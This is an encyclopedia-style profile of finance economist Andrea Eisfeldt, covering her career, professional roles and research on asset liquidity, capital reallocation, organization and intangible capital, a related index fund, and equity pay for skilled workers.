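# Andrea Eisfeldt: career and research on intangible capital, pay and generative AI

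## Training, academic posts and professional roles

Andrea L. Eisfeldt is a finance economist at the UCLA Anderson School of Management, where she holds the Laurence D. and Lori W. Fink Endowed Chair in Finance. Her research combines finance and macroeconomics. She studies how easily people can sell assets, how capital moves between firms, and what makes up a company's value. Since 2023 she has also published research on generative AI.

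Eisfeldt came to AI through her research on valuation. Much of a company's productivity comes from its employees' skill and know-how, most of which never appears on a balance sheet. She had spent about a decade studying how investors price that kind of asset, and how much of it workers own, before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. ChatGPT could do some of the work of skilled staff, which made it directly relevant to this research. With two co-authors, she set out to measure which firms' workforces it would affect and how those firms' share prices had responded.

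Eisfeldt earned her bachelor's degree at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign in 1994 and her doctorate in economics at the University of Chicago in 2000. John Cochrane and Lars Hansen, who both study how risk determines asset prices, co-chaired her doctoral committee. Douglas Diamond, best known for his theory of why banks are vulnerable to runs, also advised her. Hansen and Diamond later won Nobel prizes in economics for work in these fields.

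In 2000 she joined the Kellogg School of Management at Northwestern University, which gave her tenure in 2007. Sources differ on when she moved to UCLA. Coursalytics' *Andrea Eisfeldt*, a biography in a directory of executive courses, gives 2010. Kellogg Insight's *Andrea Eisfeldt*, on the Northwestern school's research site, lists her on the finance faculty until 2011, and other accounts also give 2011 for her move to UCLA. A move in the middle of the 2010–11 academic year would fit both dates, but that is a guess. At UCLA she teaches corporate finance, a course on bonds, options and currencies, and a course on financial technology that she developed.

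### Liquidity and the movement of capital

An asset is liquid if its owner can sell it quickly for about what it is worth. Adverse selection is one obstacle to this. Sellers know more than buyers about the quality of what they offer, so buyers suspect they are being offered the worst. Suppose a claim on a good project is worth $100, a claim on a bad one is worth $50, and only the owner can tell them apart. Owners of bad claims are always glad to sell. If nine in ten claims on the market are bad, a buyer who breaks even on average pays $55, and anyone selling a good claim loses $45. If half are good, the price is $75 and the seller of a good claim loses $25.

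Liquidity depends on how many people sell for reasons other than knowing that their asset is bad. In *Endogenous liquidity in asset markets* (2004), Eisfeldt built a model in which that number depends on investors' decisions. Higher productivity makes risky projects more rewarding, so investors start larger ones. This makes their incomes more variable, and some investors whose income is low sell good claims to raise cash. Buyers then have less reason to suspect that a claim is bad, so prices move closer to true value and the market becomes more liquid. Greater liquidity encourages further investment, because a project is more attractive if its owner can later sell it on fair terms. Changes in productivity therefore affect investment and trading volume more than they would if liquidity were fixed.

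In Eisfeldt's 2004 paper, investors choose how much risk to carry. In bad times they hold smaller risky positions and have fewer occasions to sell good assets, so a larger share of the assets for sale are bad and markets become less liquid. Eisfeldt accepts that income losses unrelated to investors' choices would have the opposite effect, because they would force people to sell good assets. The paper is theoretical, and data would be needed to tell which effect is stronger in a given downturn.

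Her next major paper, *Capital reallocation and liquidity* (2006), was empirical and dealt with machines, buildings and whole companies rather than financial claims. Eisfeldt and the finance economist Adriano Rampini compared how much capital firms sell to one another with how much the economy would gain from such sales. They took the amount sold from company accounts and inferred the gain from how much productivity varied across firms. Moving equipment adds nothing to output if every firm earns the same on its last dollar of equipment. But if one firm earns 20 cents a year on that dollar and another earns 5 cents, moving a dollar's worth from the second to the first adds 15 cents of output.

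Firms sold each other more capital in booms, although the gains from doing so appeared larger in recessions. Without obstacles, capital should move most when there is most to gain, so Eisfeldt and Rampini built a model in which moving capital is costly and calculated the cost that would reconcile the two facts. That cost had to rise substantially in recessions. They inferred it rather than observing it, and the calculation does not identify what it consists of. Adverse selection of the sort in the 2004 paper is one possible explanation. *Capital Reallocation*, Eisfeldt and Shi's 2018 review of the research that followed, adds conflicts of interest between managers and owners, and the time it takes to find a buyer.

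The same review repeated the measurements with sixteen more years of data and again found the first half of the puzzle, that reallocation rises in booms. Among publicly traded US firms since 1972, the correlation between the cyclical movements of reallocation and GDP was 0.58. About 2 percent of capital changed hands in an average year, and the rate was around 50 percent higher in boom years. Purchases of existing capital made up 28 percent of all investment by these firms.

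The second half is less certain. One of the measures is Tobin's q, the ratio of a firm's market value to the cost of its assets, and Eisfeldt and Shi found that its spread across firms had no significant relation to the business cycle. The spread of productivity growth across industries had no significant relation to it either, although the 2006 paper had found that it widened in recessions. Only the use of existing capacity differed more between industries when the economy was weak. The economist Matthias Kehrig, whom they cite, provides better support. He found, in data on individual establishments, that productivity within an industry is more unequal in recessions, mainly because the share of unproductive establishments grows. The cautious reading is that the measured gains do not rise in booms, which is enough to create the puzzle.

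Eisfeldt and Shi also concede that a wide spread does not necessarily mean a missed opportunity. A firm may earn more on its capital because it is riskier, or its equipment may be of little use to anyone else. This matters for their boldest estimate, that about half of the output lost in recessions comes from the slower flow of capital to more productive firms, because it uses the spread to measure what the economy forgoes. Other economists still accept the basic facts. Wright (2023), in *Endogenous Liquidity and Capital Reallocation*, treats them as established but thinks the reported share of used capital in investment, between 25 and 33 percent, is probably too low, partly because the data omit rentals and small and unlisted firms.

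Eisfeldt and Rampini then studied which firms buy used capital. They predicted that firms short of cash would tend to buy used machines, which cost less up front but more to maintain, and found support for this in US census data. They explained leasing in a similar way. All of this work concerns capital that an owner can sell, lease or repossess. Eisfeldt later studied another form of capital, employees' know-how, which shareholders cannot sell separately from the employees who have it.

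### Prizes, journals and associations

The 2004 paper won the Smith Breeden Distinguished Paper prize of the *Journal of Finance*. A 2008 paper with Rampini, on how managers' incentives slow the movement of capital in recessions, took second place in the Jensen Prize of the *Journal of Financial Economics*. In 2013 Eisfeldt won the Smith Breeden first prize for a study of organization capital with Dimitris Papanikolaou, which began her work on the value of key employees. Her biography at the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute lists these three awards, along with grants from the National Science Foundation and the Banque de France. A paper with Andrew Demers on the returns from renting out single-family houses won the Edwin Mills award of *Real Estate Economics* in 2022. Her profile at Cornerstone Research, a firm that supplies expert witnesses, also lists a best-paper prize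 from the *Review of Financial Studies*, but it gives neither a year nor a title, and her other biographies don't mention the prize.

Eisfeldt has been an associate editor of the *Journal of Political Economy* since 2021, according to her page at the Kent Clark Center, which polls economists and publishes their answers. She holds the same position at the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, the *Annual Review of Financial Economics* and *Journal of Finance: Insights and Perspectives*. An older list on Coursalytics names the *Review of Economic Dynamics*, the *Journal of Monetary Economics* and the *American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics*, none of which is among her current posts.

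In the polls, Eisfeldt agreed that worsening public finances have contributed substantially to the rise in long-term government bond yields. She disagreed that cutting the Federal Reserve's balance sheet by $1 trillion within a year would make markets work better, because such a large supply of bonds might unsettle interest rates. She did not answer when the center asked whether the AI boom had concentrated risk in the economy and the stock market, though the median respondent agreed that it had.

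Her main research affiliation outside UCLA is with the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private American organization through which many economists circulate their papers before publication. According to NBER's *Asset Pricing* page, she has been affiliated with NBER since 2014 and co-directs its Asset Pricing Program with Sydney Ludvigson of New York University. She is also a research associate in its programs on corporate finance and on economic fluctuations and growth.

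Eisfeldt was first elected a director of the American Finance Association, the main scholarly society in the field, according to its *AFA 2018 Election Results* (2018). The *AFA 2025 Election Results* (2025) list her as vice president, an office that normally leads to the presidency. Ludvigson, for example, was vice president in the *AFA 2024 Election Results* (2024) and became president-elect a year later, when the previous president-elect, Wei Jiang, became president. On the same schedule, Eisfeldt would become president-elect through the 2026 election and president in 2028, the year Cornerstone Research also gives.

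The Western Finance Association's *2026 Program* (2026) lists Eisfeldt as vice-president elect for 2025–26, with three people ahead of her in the order of offices. If she moves up one office a year, she would be president for 2028–29. Cornerstone Research gives a slightly different date, saying her presidency begins in 2029. She was also a founding member and later president of the Macro Finance Society.

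### Work outside the university

Eisfeldt has twice taken time away from teaching to work with investment firms. During a two-year leave from UCLA, she was chief economist of Structured Portfolio Management, a hedge fund that trades bonds and other securities that make scheduled payments. She spent a sabbatical as a consultant to AQR Capital Management, a firm that picks investments largely by statistical rules. Coursalytics quotes her as saying, "It's important to get your feet wet in what you're researching and teaching."

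Eisfeldt sits on the board of the UCLA Investment Company, which manages part of the university's endowment, and is an academic adviser to Vise, an investment-management company built around financial software. She is also a visiting scholar at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco. The fund company Simplify licenses a stock index she developed from her research on intangible assets, so she has a commercial interest in those findings.

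Eisfeldt is affiliated with Cornerstone Research, which offers her services in litigation, and she has testified in depositions, arbitrations and trials. Many of the cases are securities class actions, in which shareholders sue together over a false or misleading statement by a company. An economist in such a case has to work out whether the statement moved the share price, and how much of a later fall was due to the truth coming out rather than to other events that day. Eisfeldt faced a related problem in her study of ChatGPT, where the event was the release of a product rather than a company's statement. She has also discussed liquidity and the financial health of companies during crises such as the COVID-19 pandemic in the firm's interview series, *Experts in Focus*.

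### Book value, intangible capital and stock returns

Eisfeldt's later research relies on a few ideas from accounting and finance. A firm's book value is the recorded value of its assets minus its debts. Its market value is the total price of its shares. The two can differ widely, partly because of how accountants treat intangible capital, which means lasting productive assets without physical form, such as software, brands, know-how and ways of organizing work.

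If a firm spends $10 million in cash on a machine, its book value at first stays the same because the machine replaces the cash. Accountants then write the machine down over the years it is used. If the firm spends the $10 million on training its staff, accountants treat the whole sum as a cost of that year, and book value falls by $10 million before tax. The training may raise profits for as long as the machine does. Investors who expect those profits will pay for them, so the firm's market value can hold up while its book value drops. An economist who uses book value to judge which shares are cheap will then misjudge the firms that invest most in their staff.

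The expected return on a share is the gain investors anticipate on average. If people expect a share to be worth $110 in a year, including any dividend, its expected return is 10 percent at a price of $100 and about 22 percent at a price of $90. Investors who see more risk in the share will pay only the lower price, so a high expected return is often compensation for risk rather than a sign of a bargain. Economists cannot observe expected returns directly and usually estimate them from average returns over many past years.

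To find out whether one kind of firm earns more than another, researchers often use a long-short portfolio. They buy one group of stocks and sell another short, which means borrowing shares, selling them, and buying them back later to return them. Movements that affect both groups equally cancel out, so the portfolio's return reflects the difference between the groups. If the first group falls by 10 percent and the second by 13, the portfolio gains about 3 percent of the amount invested on each side.

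Eisfeldt has used long-short portfolios to study organization capital over decades and ChatGPT over days. If the firms held long earn higher returns on average over decades, the gap may be the reward for a risk they carry. When a gap opens in the two weeks after an unexpected announcement, it more likely means that investors have changed their minds about what the firms are worth.

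## Organization capital and the measurement of value in stocks

A machine can work in only one factory at a time, but software, or a good way of running a warehouse, can be used at a hundred sites at once without leaving less for any of them. In *The Economics of Intangible Capital* (2022), Eisfeldt, Nicolas Crouzet, Janice Eberly and Dimitris Papanikolaou explain that this is because intangibles consist of information, which must be stored somewhere, such as in a document, a computer or a person's head. This also makes intangibles hard to keep exclusive, because a rival can copy a file and an employee can resign. In a later model by the same four economists, easier copying helps growth by letting firms use their know-how in more places, but it also helps outsiders take that know-how. Where property rights are weak, growth can slow when the technology for copying improves.

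If know-how is stored in people, shareholders depend on those people staying. In *Organization Capital and the Cross-Section of Expected Returns* (2013), Eisfeldt and Papanikolaou worked out what this means for stock returns. They studied organization capital, the intangible capital that resides in a firm's key talent and whose efficiency is specific to the firm. Key talent means the managers and skilled staff without whom that capital loses much of its value.

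### Why shareholders bear the risk

In the basic model, a firm uses physical capital K and organization capital O to produce output of θ × (K + E × O), where θ is the productivity of the whole economy and E is the efficiency of this firm's organization. Key talent can leave, take the organization capital with them and run it at efficiency X in a new firm. X is the same for everyone, and it rises and falls unpredictably as new ways of organizing work appear.

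What they could earn by leaving is their outside option. To keep them, the firm has to promise them at least that much, and in the model it promises exactly that much. Shareholders keep the rest, so their claim is worth

V = (θ / r) × [K + O × (E + P − X)]

where r is the discount rate and P reflects the chance to adopt a better way of working later. When X rises, P rises too, but by less, so shareholders lose. Key talent do not leave the moment X passes E. They can move only once in this version of the model, so they wait until the gain is large enough. By then E + P equals X, and the shareholders' part of the organization capital is worth nothing.

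Two hypothetical companies each have shares worth $200 million. The first has machines worth $180 million and know-how worth $50 million, of which its key staff could take $30 million elsewhere. The second has machines worth $120 million and know-how worth $200 million, of which its key staff could take $120 million. If the amount staff could take rises by a quarter, the first company's shareholders lose $7.5 million, about 4 percent of their holding, while the second's lose $30 million, or 15 percent.

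Investors can't diversify this risk away, because X changes for all firms at once. But they demand a higher return for bearing it only if the losses come when money is especially valuable to them. Eisfeldt and Papanikolaou argue that the losses do come at such times, because reorganizing firms uses up resources immediately and raises output only later, leaving people with less to consume in the short run. They acknowledge that this depends on investors' preferences, since the prospect of a richer future has the opposite effect.

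They set the size of this effect at −0.53 so that a fuller version of the model would match the return gap in the data. The match is therefore not independent evidence. However, they also estimated the effect separately from the returns of 30 industries and got values between −0.42 and −0.67.

### Measuring organization capital from overhead

Eisfeldt and Papanikolaou estimated organization capital from selling, general and administrative expense, the line in company accounts for overhead such as office salaries, training, consulting and computer systems. They treated all of this spending as investment that wears out over time:

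Oₜ = (1 − δ) × Oₜ₋₁ + Sₜ

S is the year's overhead, adjusted for inflation, and δ is the depreciation rate. They set δ at 15 percent, the rate US government statisticians used for research and development (R&D).

The calculation also needs a starting stock, O₀ = S₁ / (g + δ), where g is the average growth of overhead, 10 percent a year in their sample. A firm whose first recorded overhead is $100 million starts with 100 / 0.25 = $400 million. Depreciation of 15 percent reduces that to $340 million, and the year's spending raises it to $440 million, a 10 percent increase that matches g. The formula gives the stock a firm would have if its overhead had always grown at the average rate.

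Much overhead is a running cost rather than an investment. A lawyer's bill for a routine contract, for example, builds nothing that lasts. Firms in different industries also count different costs as overhead. To deal with these problems, Eisfeldt and Papanikolaou relied on rankings rather than dollar amounts. They divided each firm's organization capital by its book assets and compared it only with firms in the same industry, using 17 industries. If only 30 percent of overhead is investment at every firm in an industry, all the estimates are too high by the same proportion and the ranking stays the same. Differences within an industry remain a problem, since a retailer with a bloated head office will rank above a lean competitor.

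They also checked the measure against other evidence. In a random sample of annual reports, 48 percent of firms in the top fifth listed the loss of key personnel as a risk, against 20 percent in the bottom fifth. Firms in the top fifth spent 2.1 percent of their assets on information technology, against 1.2 percent in the bottom fifth. Firms with more organization capital tended to score higher in an interview survey of management practices, though the result was only marginally statistically significant. Executive pay was more than twice as large relative to assets in the top fifth, but those firms were much smaller, which may explain part of the difference. The checks suggest that the measure picks up more than waste, but they can't show how much of a given firm's overhead is investment.

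### Stock returns and competing explanations

The sample covered 5,917 non-financial US firms, about 60 percent of the stock market by value, from 1970 to 2008. Each June, Eisfeldt and Papanikolaou sorted the firms in every industry into fifths by their ratio of organization capital to assets. They then combined the fifths across industries, giving larger firms more weight.

The bottom fifth returned 4.2 percent a year more than a risk-free investment and the top fifth 8.8 percent more, a gap of 4.6 percentage points. Much of the gap comes from the top fifth, because the second-highest fifth earned only 6.0 percent. The published standard error implies a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 1.4 to 7.8 points, so the gap is probably real but its size is uncertain.

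Ordinary market risk does not explain the gap, since the top fifth moved less with the market than the bottom fifth did. The gap was still 4.2 points after adjusting for the market and for the returns associated with small firms, cheap shares and shares that have recently risen. But comparing firms within industries matters. When Eisfeldt and Papanikolaou sorted all firms together in *Internet Appendix to "Organization Capital and the Cross-Section of Expected Returns"*, the gap shrank to 3.9 points and was no longer significant at the usual 5 percent level.

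If the model is right, a portfolio that buys the top fifth and sells the bottom fifth should lose money when key talent's outside options improve. Nobody can observe those options directly, so Eisfeldt and Papanikolaou looked at things that should rise with them. When the portfolio lost 1 percent, top executives' pay rose 0.3 to 1.1 percent, mostly in the following year. Poor returns also went with more sales of capital between firms, chief executive turnover and management buyouts. New stock market listings showed the same pattern, but not after adjusting for the market's return.

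These results count against one rival explanation, that organization capital has good and bad years of its own. If that were the explanation, pay and investment in organization capital should rise when the portfolio does well, but in the data they fall.

Another rival explanation is that overhead is a fixed cost, which would make profits more sensitive to recessions. When a firm's own sales rose 1 percent, its profits rose about 1.4 percent in the top fifth and 1.1 percent in the bottom fifth. But the top fifth's profits were no more sensitive to the growth of the whole economy, and its shares did not move more closely with the market when investors appeared to demand higher returns for holding stocks.

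The comparison with other accounting items is less clear-cut. Adding up the direct cost of making goods produced a gap of 4.2 points, although it should not produce a similar gap if the result is about organization capital. Most of that gap disappeared after Eisfeldt and Papanikolaou adjusted for size, valuation and recent returns, whereas the gap for organization capital did not. Accumulated sales also produced a gap, of 4.4 points. Eisfeldt and Papanikolaou reply that firms with higher output invest more in organization capital, and they found that organization capital relative to sales still predicted returns after the same adjustments. Accumulated R&D and advertising each produced a gap of only 1.8 points, which could easily be due to chance.

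All these rival explanations attribute the higher return to some kind of risk. A simpler possibility is that investors undervalue firms whose main investments don't appear on the balance sheet. The evidence on pay favors the risk explanation, because mispricing would not obviously explain why executives earn more after the portfolio falls. But that evidence rests on fewer than forty years of annual data, and some of the higher return could still come from mispricing.

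### Adding intangibles to book value

The 2013 measure compares two accounting figures and does not use the share price. Value investors compare the share price with some measure of what the firm owns, usually its book value, and look for shares that are cheap relative to it. Eugene Fama and Kenneth French turned this into a standard long-short portfolio, the value factor, which buys firms with a high ratio of book to market value and sells firms with a low one. By the late 2010s the value factor had done badly for at least a decade. *Intangible Value* (Eisfeldt, Kim and Papanikolaou 2021), published in the *Critical Finance Review* in 2022, argues that this is partly because book value leaves out most intangible capital.

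Their correction adds accumulated overhead to book value, this time with depreciation of 20 percent, and subtracts goodwill. Goodwill is the amount paid for an acquired company above the value of its identifiable assets, and keeping it would count some intangibles twice. Suppose a firm has a book value of $100 million, including $10 million of goodwill, and accumulated overhead of $60 million. If its shares are worth $300 million, its ratio of book to market value rises from 0.33 to 0.50. The new factor otherwise follows Fama and French's method but compares firms within industries.

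From 1975 to 2018, the new factor returned 2.1 percentage points a year more than the original. The gap was larger after 2007, mainly because the original did badly; the new factor's own return was positive but too small to distinguish from zero. Firms in its long portfolio were more productive and had less debt relative to earnings than those in the original's. Eisfeldt and colleagues found that a small part of the improvement came from comparing firms within industries rather than from adding intangibles. The new factor was only slightly better than the original at explaining the returns of other portfolios.

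An independent study, Park's *An Intangible-Adjusted Book-to-Market Ratio Still Predicts Stock Returns* (2022), found a similar advantage. It also added intangibles and removed goodwill, and reported an average return of 5.9 percent a year from 1976 to 2017, compared with 3.9 percent for an equivalent portfolio without the adjustment. The two studies cover nearly the same firms and years, so Park's result shows that the finding holds under a different method, but not that it will hold in new data.

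### How much overhead is investment?

The share of overhead that counts as investment matters more for *Intangible Value* than it did in 2013, because the paper adds the resulting estimate to book value. For example, two firms in the same industry might each have a market value of $200 million. The first has a book value of $100 million and accumulated overhead of $50 million, and the second has a book value of $40 million and accumulated overhead of $120 million. If all overhead is investment, the second firm looks cheaper, because its ratio of adjusted book value to market value is 0.80, against 0.75 for the first. If only 30 percent of overhead is investment, the first firm looks much cheaper, at 0.58 against 0.38.

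One version of the factor avoids this problem by ranking firms only on accumulated overhead relative to market value. The ranking is the same whatever share of overhead is counted, as long as that share is the same for every firm. Eisfeldt and colleagues found that this version returned 2.9 percentage points a year more than the original value factor, which suggests that the improvement doesn't depend on counting every dollar of overhead.

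The best-known alternative, by Peters and Taylor, counts all R&D but only 30 percent of other overhead. Eisfeldt and colleagues object that the 30 percent comes from an estimate for six pharmaceutical firms. Ewens, Peters and Wang, who later made the same criticism, used market prices to estimate separate shares for different industries. Eisfeldt and colleagues also note that in a typical industry, more than half of the R&D figures are missing from company accounts. Many researchers treat these gaps as zeros, which understates what some firms invest.

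They compared their factor with one that used Peters and Taylor's method and did not sort within industries. After allowing for how the two moved together, theirs earned 2.4 percentage points a year more, although the difference was not significant after 2007. Because the factors differ in both method and sorting, the comparison can't show that counting all overhead is better. A higher return is also weak evidence that a measure of capital is accurate. Other researchers have kept looking for better measures. *Intangible Capital in Factor Models* applies a new estimate of unrecorded intangibles to investment and profitability as well as book value, and reports that this improves Fama and French's models.

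Eisfeldt's more recent approach uses the text of companies' annual reports instead of overhead. *Intangible Intensity* (Eisfeldt, Hartman-Glaser and colleagues, 2026) scores that text for how strongly it points to intangible investment, which it divides into knowledge, customer relationships and organization capital. This responds to the main objection, because a description of spending can help separate investment from running costs, which the total cannot do. The new weakness is that managers choose what to describe and may present ordinary costs as investment. Eisfeldt and her colleagues offer the scores as a complement to financial statements.

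Under the new measure, the firms whose reports emphasize organization capital are large, established companies with many physical assets. The firms that ranked highest on the 2013 measure were small and had relatively few physical assets. The 2013 measure divides by assets, which pushes asset-heavy firms down the ranking and may explain some of the difference. Even so, the two measures seem to identify different kinds of firm, and the return gap found with one may not appear with the other.

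### The index and the fund

Investors can buy a fund based on this research. In April 2024 Simplify launched NXTI, which tracks the NEXT Intangible Core Index, an index Simplify licenses from Eisfeldt. She has a commercial interest in the fund and has helped to promote it. Her website has a page for Simplify's funds, and she presented NXTI in the company's webcast *NXTI Fund Deep Dive Live* (2026).

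According to Simplify's *NXTI Fact Sheet 2Q26* (2026), the index starts with the 2,000 largest US companies and selects the 200 with the most intangible capital relative to book assets, compared with others in their sector. It estimates intangible capital from overhead, so the objections to that method apply here. The ratio is close to the one in the 2013 paper and does not measure whether a share is cheap. The fund only buys shares, whereas the 2013 result came from a long-short portfolio.

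Simplify's *NXTI Fact Sheet 1Q25* (2025) shows that the fund beat the broad US market in its first year, gaining 14.9 percent by the end of March 2025, against 11.6 percent for the Russell 3000 index. By the end of June 2026 it had fallen behind, with a return of 18.6 percent a year since its launch, against 21.0 percent for the Russell 3000. Fees explain little of the shortfall, because the index the fund tracks returned only 19.5 percent before costs. Simplify's fact sheets do not compare the fund with a value index. Two years is too short to judge the research, since the long-short return in the 2013 study typically varied by about 10 percentage points from one year to the next.

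## Executive pay, employee shares and the capital that workers own

If key staff can leave and take their know-how with them, part of a firm's value belongs to them rather than to shareholders. Eisfeldt has tried to measure that part and explain how firms pay it. Her first papers on pay dealt with chief executives and other managers. Later ones also cover engineers and other skilled employees, who as a group receive far more in shares and options than top executives do.

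### Paying managers to give up capital

Eisfeldt and Rampini's 2006 paper implied that moving capital costs more in recessions but did not establish why. In *Managerial incentives, capital reallocation, and the business cycle* (2008), they proposed that managers' incentives are the reason. A manager usually knows better than the owners how productive a business is in her hands, and she enjoys running it. If she admits that its assets would earn more elsewhere, she loses control of them, so the owners have to pay her to admit it.

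Suppose a division is worth $80 million under its present manager and $86 million to another firm, and the manager values running it at $4 million. A bonus of just over $4 million persuades her to give it up, and the owners keep almost $2 million of the gain. If the division were worth only $83 million to the other firm, the bonus would exceed the $3 million gain, so the division would not be sold.

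In the model, firms must offer managers more in a boom, when many firms are hiring. They can pay the extra as bonuses for giving up capital, so the bonuses add little to their costs. In a downturn managers will work for less, and the same bonus is an extra expense, so owners leave more capital with managers who use it badly. Bonuses, management changes and sales of capital should therefore all rise in booms.

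Eisfeldt and Rampini found that executive pay and chief executive turnover rise strongly in booms. That fits their model, but pay that depends on profits or share prices would rise in booms anyway. If the model is right, a large payment to the head of an unproductive business can benefit shareholders, provided it frees the assets for someone else. Kellogg Insight covered the research under the headline "Bonuses Despite Billion Dollar Bailouts".

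### When an industry needs a different chief executive

Boards are more likely to dismiss chief executives whose firms do worse than the rest of their industry, as one would expect if boards judge skill. They also dismiss more chief executives when the whole industry does badly. In *CEO turnover in a competitive assignment framework* (2013), Eisfeldt and Camelia Kuhnen argue that dismissals during an industry downturn, which look like punishment for bad luck, can be a sensible response to a change in the skills firms need.

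In their model, managers differ in several skills, and firms compete for the managers who suit them best. A change in industry conditions alters the value of each skill, and so alters what both the firm and its chief executive could get elsewhere. For example, a chief executive might score 9 out of 10 for expanding a business and 4 for cutting costs, while a rival scores 5 and 8. If expansion counts for 80 percent of the job and cost-cutting for 20 percent, her overall score is 8.0 and the rival's is 5.6. If a slump reverses those weights, her score falls to 5.0 and the rival's rises to 7.4, so the board may replace her even if she has made no mistakes.

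Eisfeldt and Kuhnen tested the model on chief executive turnover from 1992 to 2006. The data supported its predictions about the kind of manager firms hire next and that manager's pay and performance. The findings on new managers are stronger evidence for the model than the dismissals, because a board that only wanted a scapegoat would have no particular reason to look for different skills. Some boards may still punish bad luck, but a high dismissal rate in a struggling industry does not prove that they do.

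### Capital in neither book nor market value

In *The Value and Ownership of Intangible Capital* (2014), Eisfeldt and Papanikolaou used accounting data to estimate how much of the US capital stock belongs to key talent. They relied on a sharing rule like the one in their 2013 model, in which key talent receive what they could get by leaving and shareholders keep the rest.

The company in the earlier example has machines worth $120 million and know-how worth $200 million, of which key staff could take $120 million elsewhere. If the company has no debt, its book value is about $120 million, because accountants leave out the know-how. Its market value is $200 million, because investors pay for the machines and the $80 million of know-how that shareholders can keep. The company's capital is worth $320 million in all, but neither book value nor market value includes the staff's $120 million of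 know-how.

*Intangible Value* adds intangibles to book value, but some of those intangibles belong to staff, so it matters who owns them as well as how they are measured. The estimate of what staff own depends on the accuracy of the estimate of total know-how. If that total counts running costs as investment, the staff's share will include capital that doesn't exist.

### Measuring pay in shares

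Firms also give employees part of the company as equity pay. This includes restricted stock, which employees receive in full only after a waiting period, and stock options, which let them buy shares at a fixed price. In *Human Capitalists* (2022), Eisfeldt, Falato and Xiaolan measured how much equity pay US manufacturers give skilled employees. They call those who receive much of their income this way human capitalists, because they are both workers and part-owners.

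Official wage statistics miss much of this income. The tax code treats the gains on some options as capital gains, so they never count as wages. Most other equity pay counts only when shares vest, at the end of a waiting period, or when employees use their options. Eisfeldt and colleagues give the example of grants that grow by 12 percent a year and take five years to vest. The grants vesting now are about 55 percent as large as today's new grants. If two-thirds of them count as wages, the statistics capture about 37 percent of what firms are now granting. The delay matters only while grants are growing, and if they leveled off, the statistics would capture two-thirds.

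To get around this, Eisfeldt and colleagues used the number of shares that listed firms set aside for employees, which firms must disclose because issuing them dilutes other shareholders. PayPal's filing for its stock market listing, for example, showed 60.5 million shares outstanding and 11.0 million in reserve for existing and future options, according to Zwick (2022), in *Comments on "Human Capitalists"*. The reserve is a stock that builds up over several years, so they converted it into an annual flow:

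new grants = value of reserved shares / average years in reserve

Detailed data for 1996 to 2005 gave an average of 5.69 years. They rounded this up to six, which slightly lowers the estimate. A firm with $600 million of reserved shares would therefore grant $100 million a year. They applied the method to 5,271 firms from 1960 to 2019 and collected the figures after 2005 by hand from company filings.

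The weakest step is applying one decade's average to all sixty years. If shares stayed in reserve for five years, the estimate would be about 17 percent too low, and if they stayed for eight, a third too high. A rising stock market makes the reserve more valuable even if a firm grants no more shares, so Eisfeldt and colleagues also compared the reserve with each firm's market value. The average ratio rose from 3 percent in the 1980s to 10 percent in the 2010s, so higher share prices can't fully explain the reserve's growth.

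They describe that 10 percent as the part of these companies that human capitalists own. This overstates their ownership, because the reserve includes shares that firms have not yet granted, and employees with options still have to pay for the shares.

Company filings don't show who receives the grants either. Eisfeldt and colleagues assigned all the grants to skilled employees, whom they identified as staff outside production. Tax data suggest this is roughly right, since 97 percent of equity pay goes to the best-paid tenth of earners. People below the level of top executive receive 78 percent of it.

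### What equity pay does to labor's share

Labor's share is the fraction of value added (a firm's sales minus what it pays for materials and other inputs) that goes to workers. In US manufacturing, skilled employees' wages fell from 17 percent of value added in the 1980s to 11 percent in the 2010s. Equity pay added about 6 percent of value added in the 2010s and made up 36 percent of skilled employees' pay. Together, wages and equity pay came to 17 percent of value added, about one point below their combined level in the 1980s.

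Counting equity pay reduces the measured fall in the labor share for all manufacturing workers by 32 percent, so about two-thirds of the fall remains. Most of that is a loss for less skilled workers. Counting equity pay also widens the measured gap between skilled and less skilled workers. Skilled employees received a third of all labor income at the start of the 1960s and two-thirds in the 2010s.

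The size of the correction depends on the data. The 32 percent comes from census figures that include only wages. Many studies of labor's share instead use Bureau of Economic Analysis figures, which already include some equity pay. After removing that part to avoid counting it twice, Eisfeldt and colleagues found that equity pay reduces the fall in labor's share in manufacturing by 20 percent.

The paper's estimates have also changed between versions. In an early draft, equity made up almost 45 percent of skilled employees' pay. *Human Capitalists* (2019), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, said the draft implied that labor's share of the US economy had perhaps not fallen much. The published figures don't support that conclusion, even for manufacturing.

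### Cheaper equipment and skilled labor

*Human Capitalists* also argues that skilled employees have kept their share while others lost theirs because equipment, especially computers, has become cheaper and makes skilled employees more productive. NBER's *The Rise of High-Skilled Workers as 'Human Capitalists'* gives the example of firms that buy more powerful computers and get more from their skilled staff, while machines take over some of the work of less skilled staff.

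Eisfeldt and colleagues describe production with physical capital K, the human capital of skilled employees H, and less skilled labor N:

output = z × [a × (b × K^ρ + (1 − b) × H^ρ)^(σ/ρ) + (1 − a) × N^σ]^(1/σ)

Here z is productivity and a and b are weights. The number ρ determines how easily firms can replace skilled employees with equipment, and σ does the same for less skilled labor. The usual measure is the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which firms change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 percent. It is 1/(1 − ρ) for skilled employees and 1/(1 − σ) for the less skilled.

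An elasticity of 1, as in the standard Cobb–Douglas model, means that cheaper equipment doesn't change how spending is divided between equipment and skilled labor. If the elasticity is below 1, the two inputs are complements in the sense used here. With an elasticity of 0.66, a 10 percent fall in the relative price of equipment leads firms to use about 7 percent more of it for each unit of skilled labor. Spending on equipment then falls by about 3.5 percent relative to skilled pay, so skilled employees receive a larger share of the combined spending.

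Eisfeldt and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution between equipment and skilled labor of 1.09 when they count only wages, which would make skilled employees slight substitutes for equipment. When they include equity pay, the estimate falls to 0.66, almost the same as the 0.67 that Krusell and three co-authors found in 2000 with data up to 1992. The elasticity for less skilled labor is 1.28, so cheaper equipment reduces that group's share.

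The result would hold even if some equity pay were an extra payment to stop skilled employees leaving rather than a reward for what they produce. The two inputs count as complements if as little as 17 percent of equity pay rewards what employees produce. To estimate the actual share, Eisfeldt and colleagues first compared industries in which equipment prices fell at different rates, which gave a ρ of −0.51. They then found that the data over time give the same value if 98 percent of equity pay rewards what employees produce. This suggests that equity pay has almost entirely replaced wages rather than added to them.

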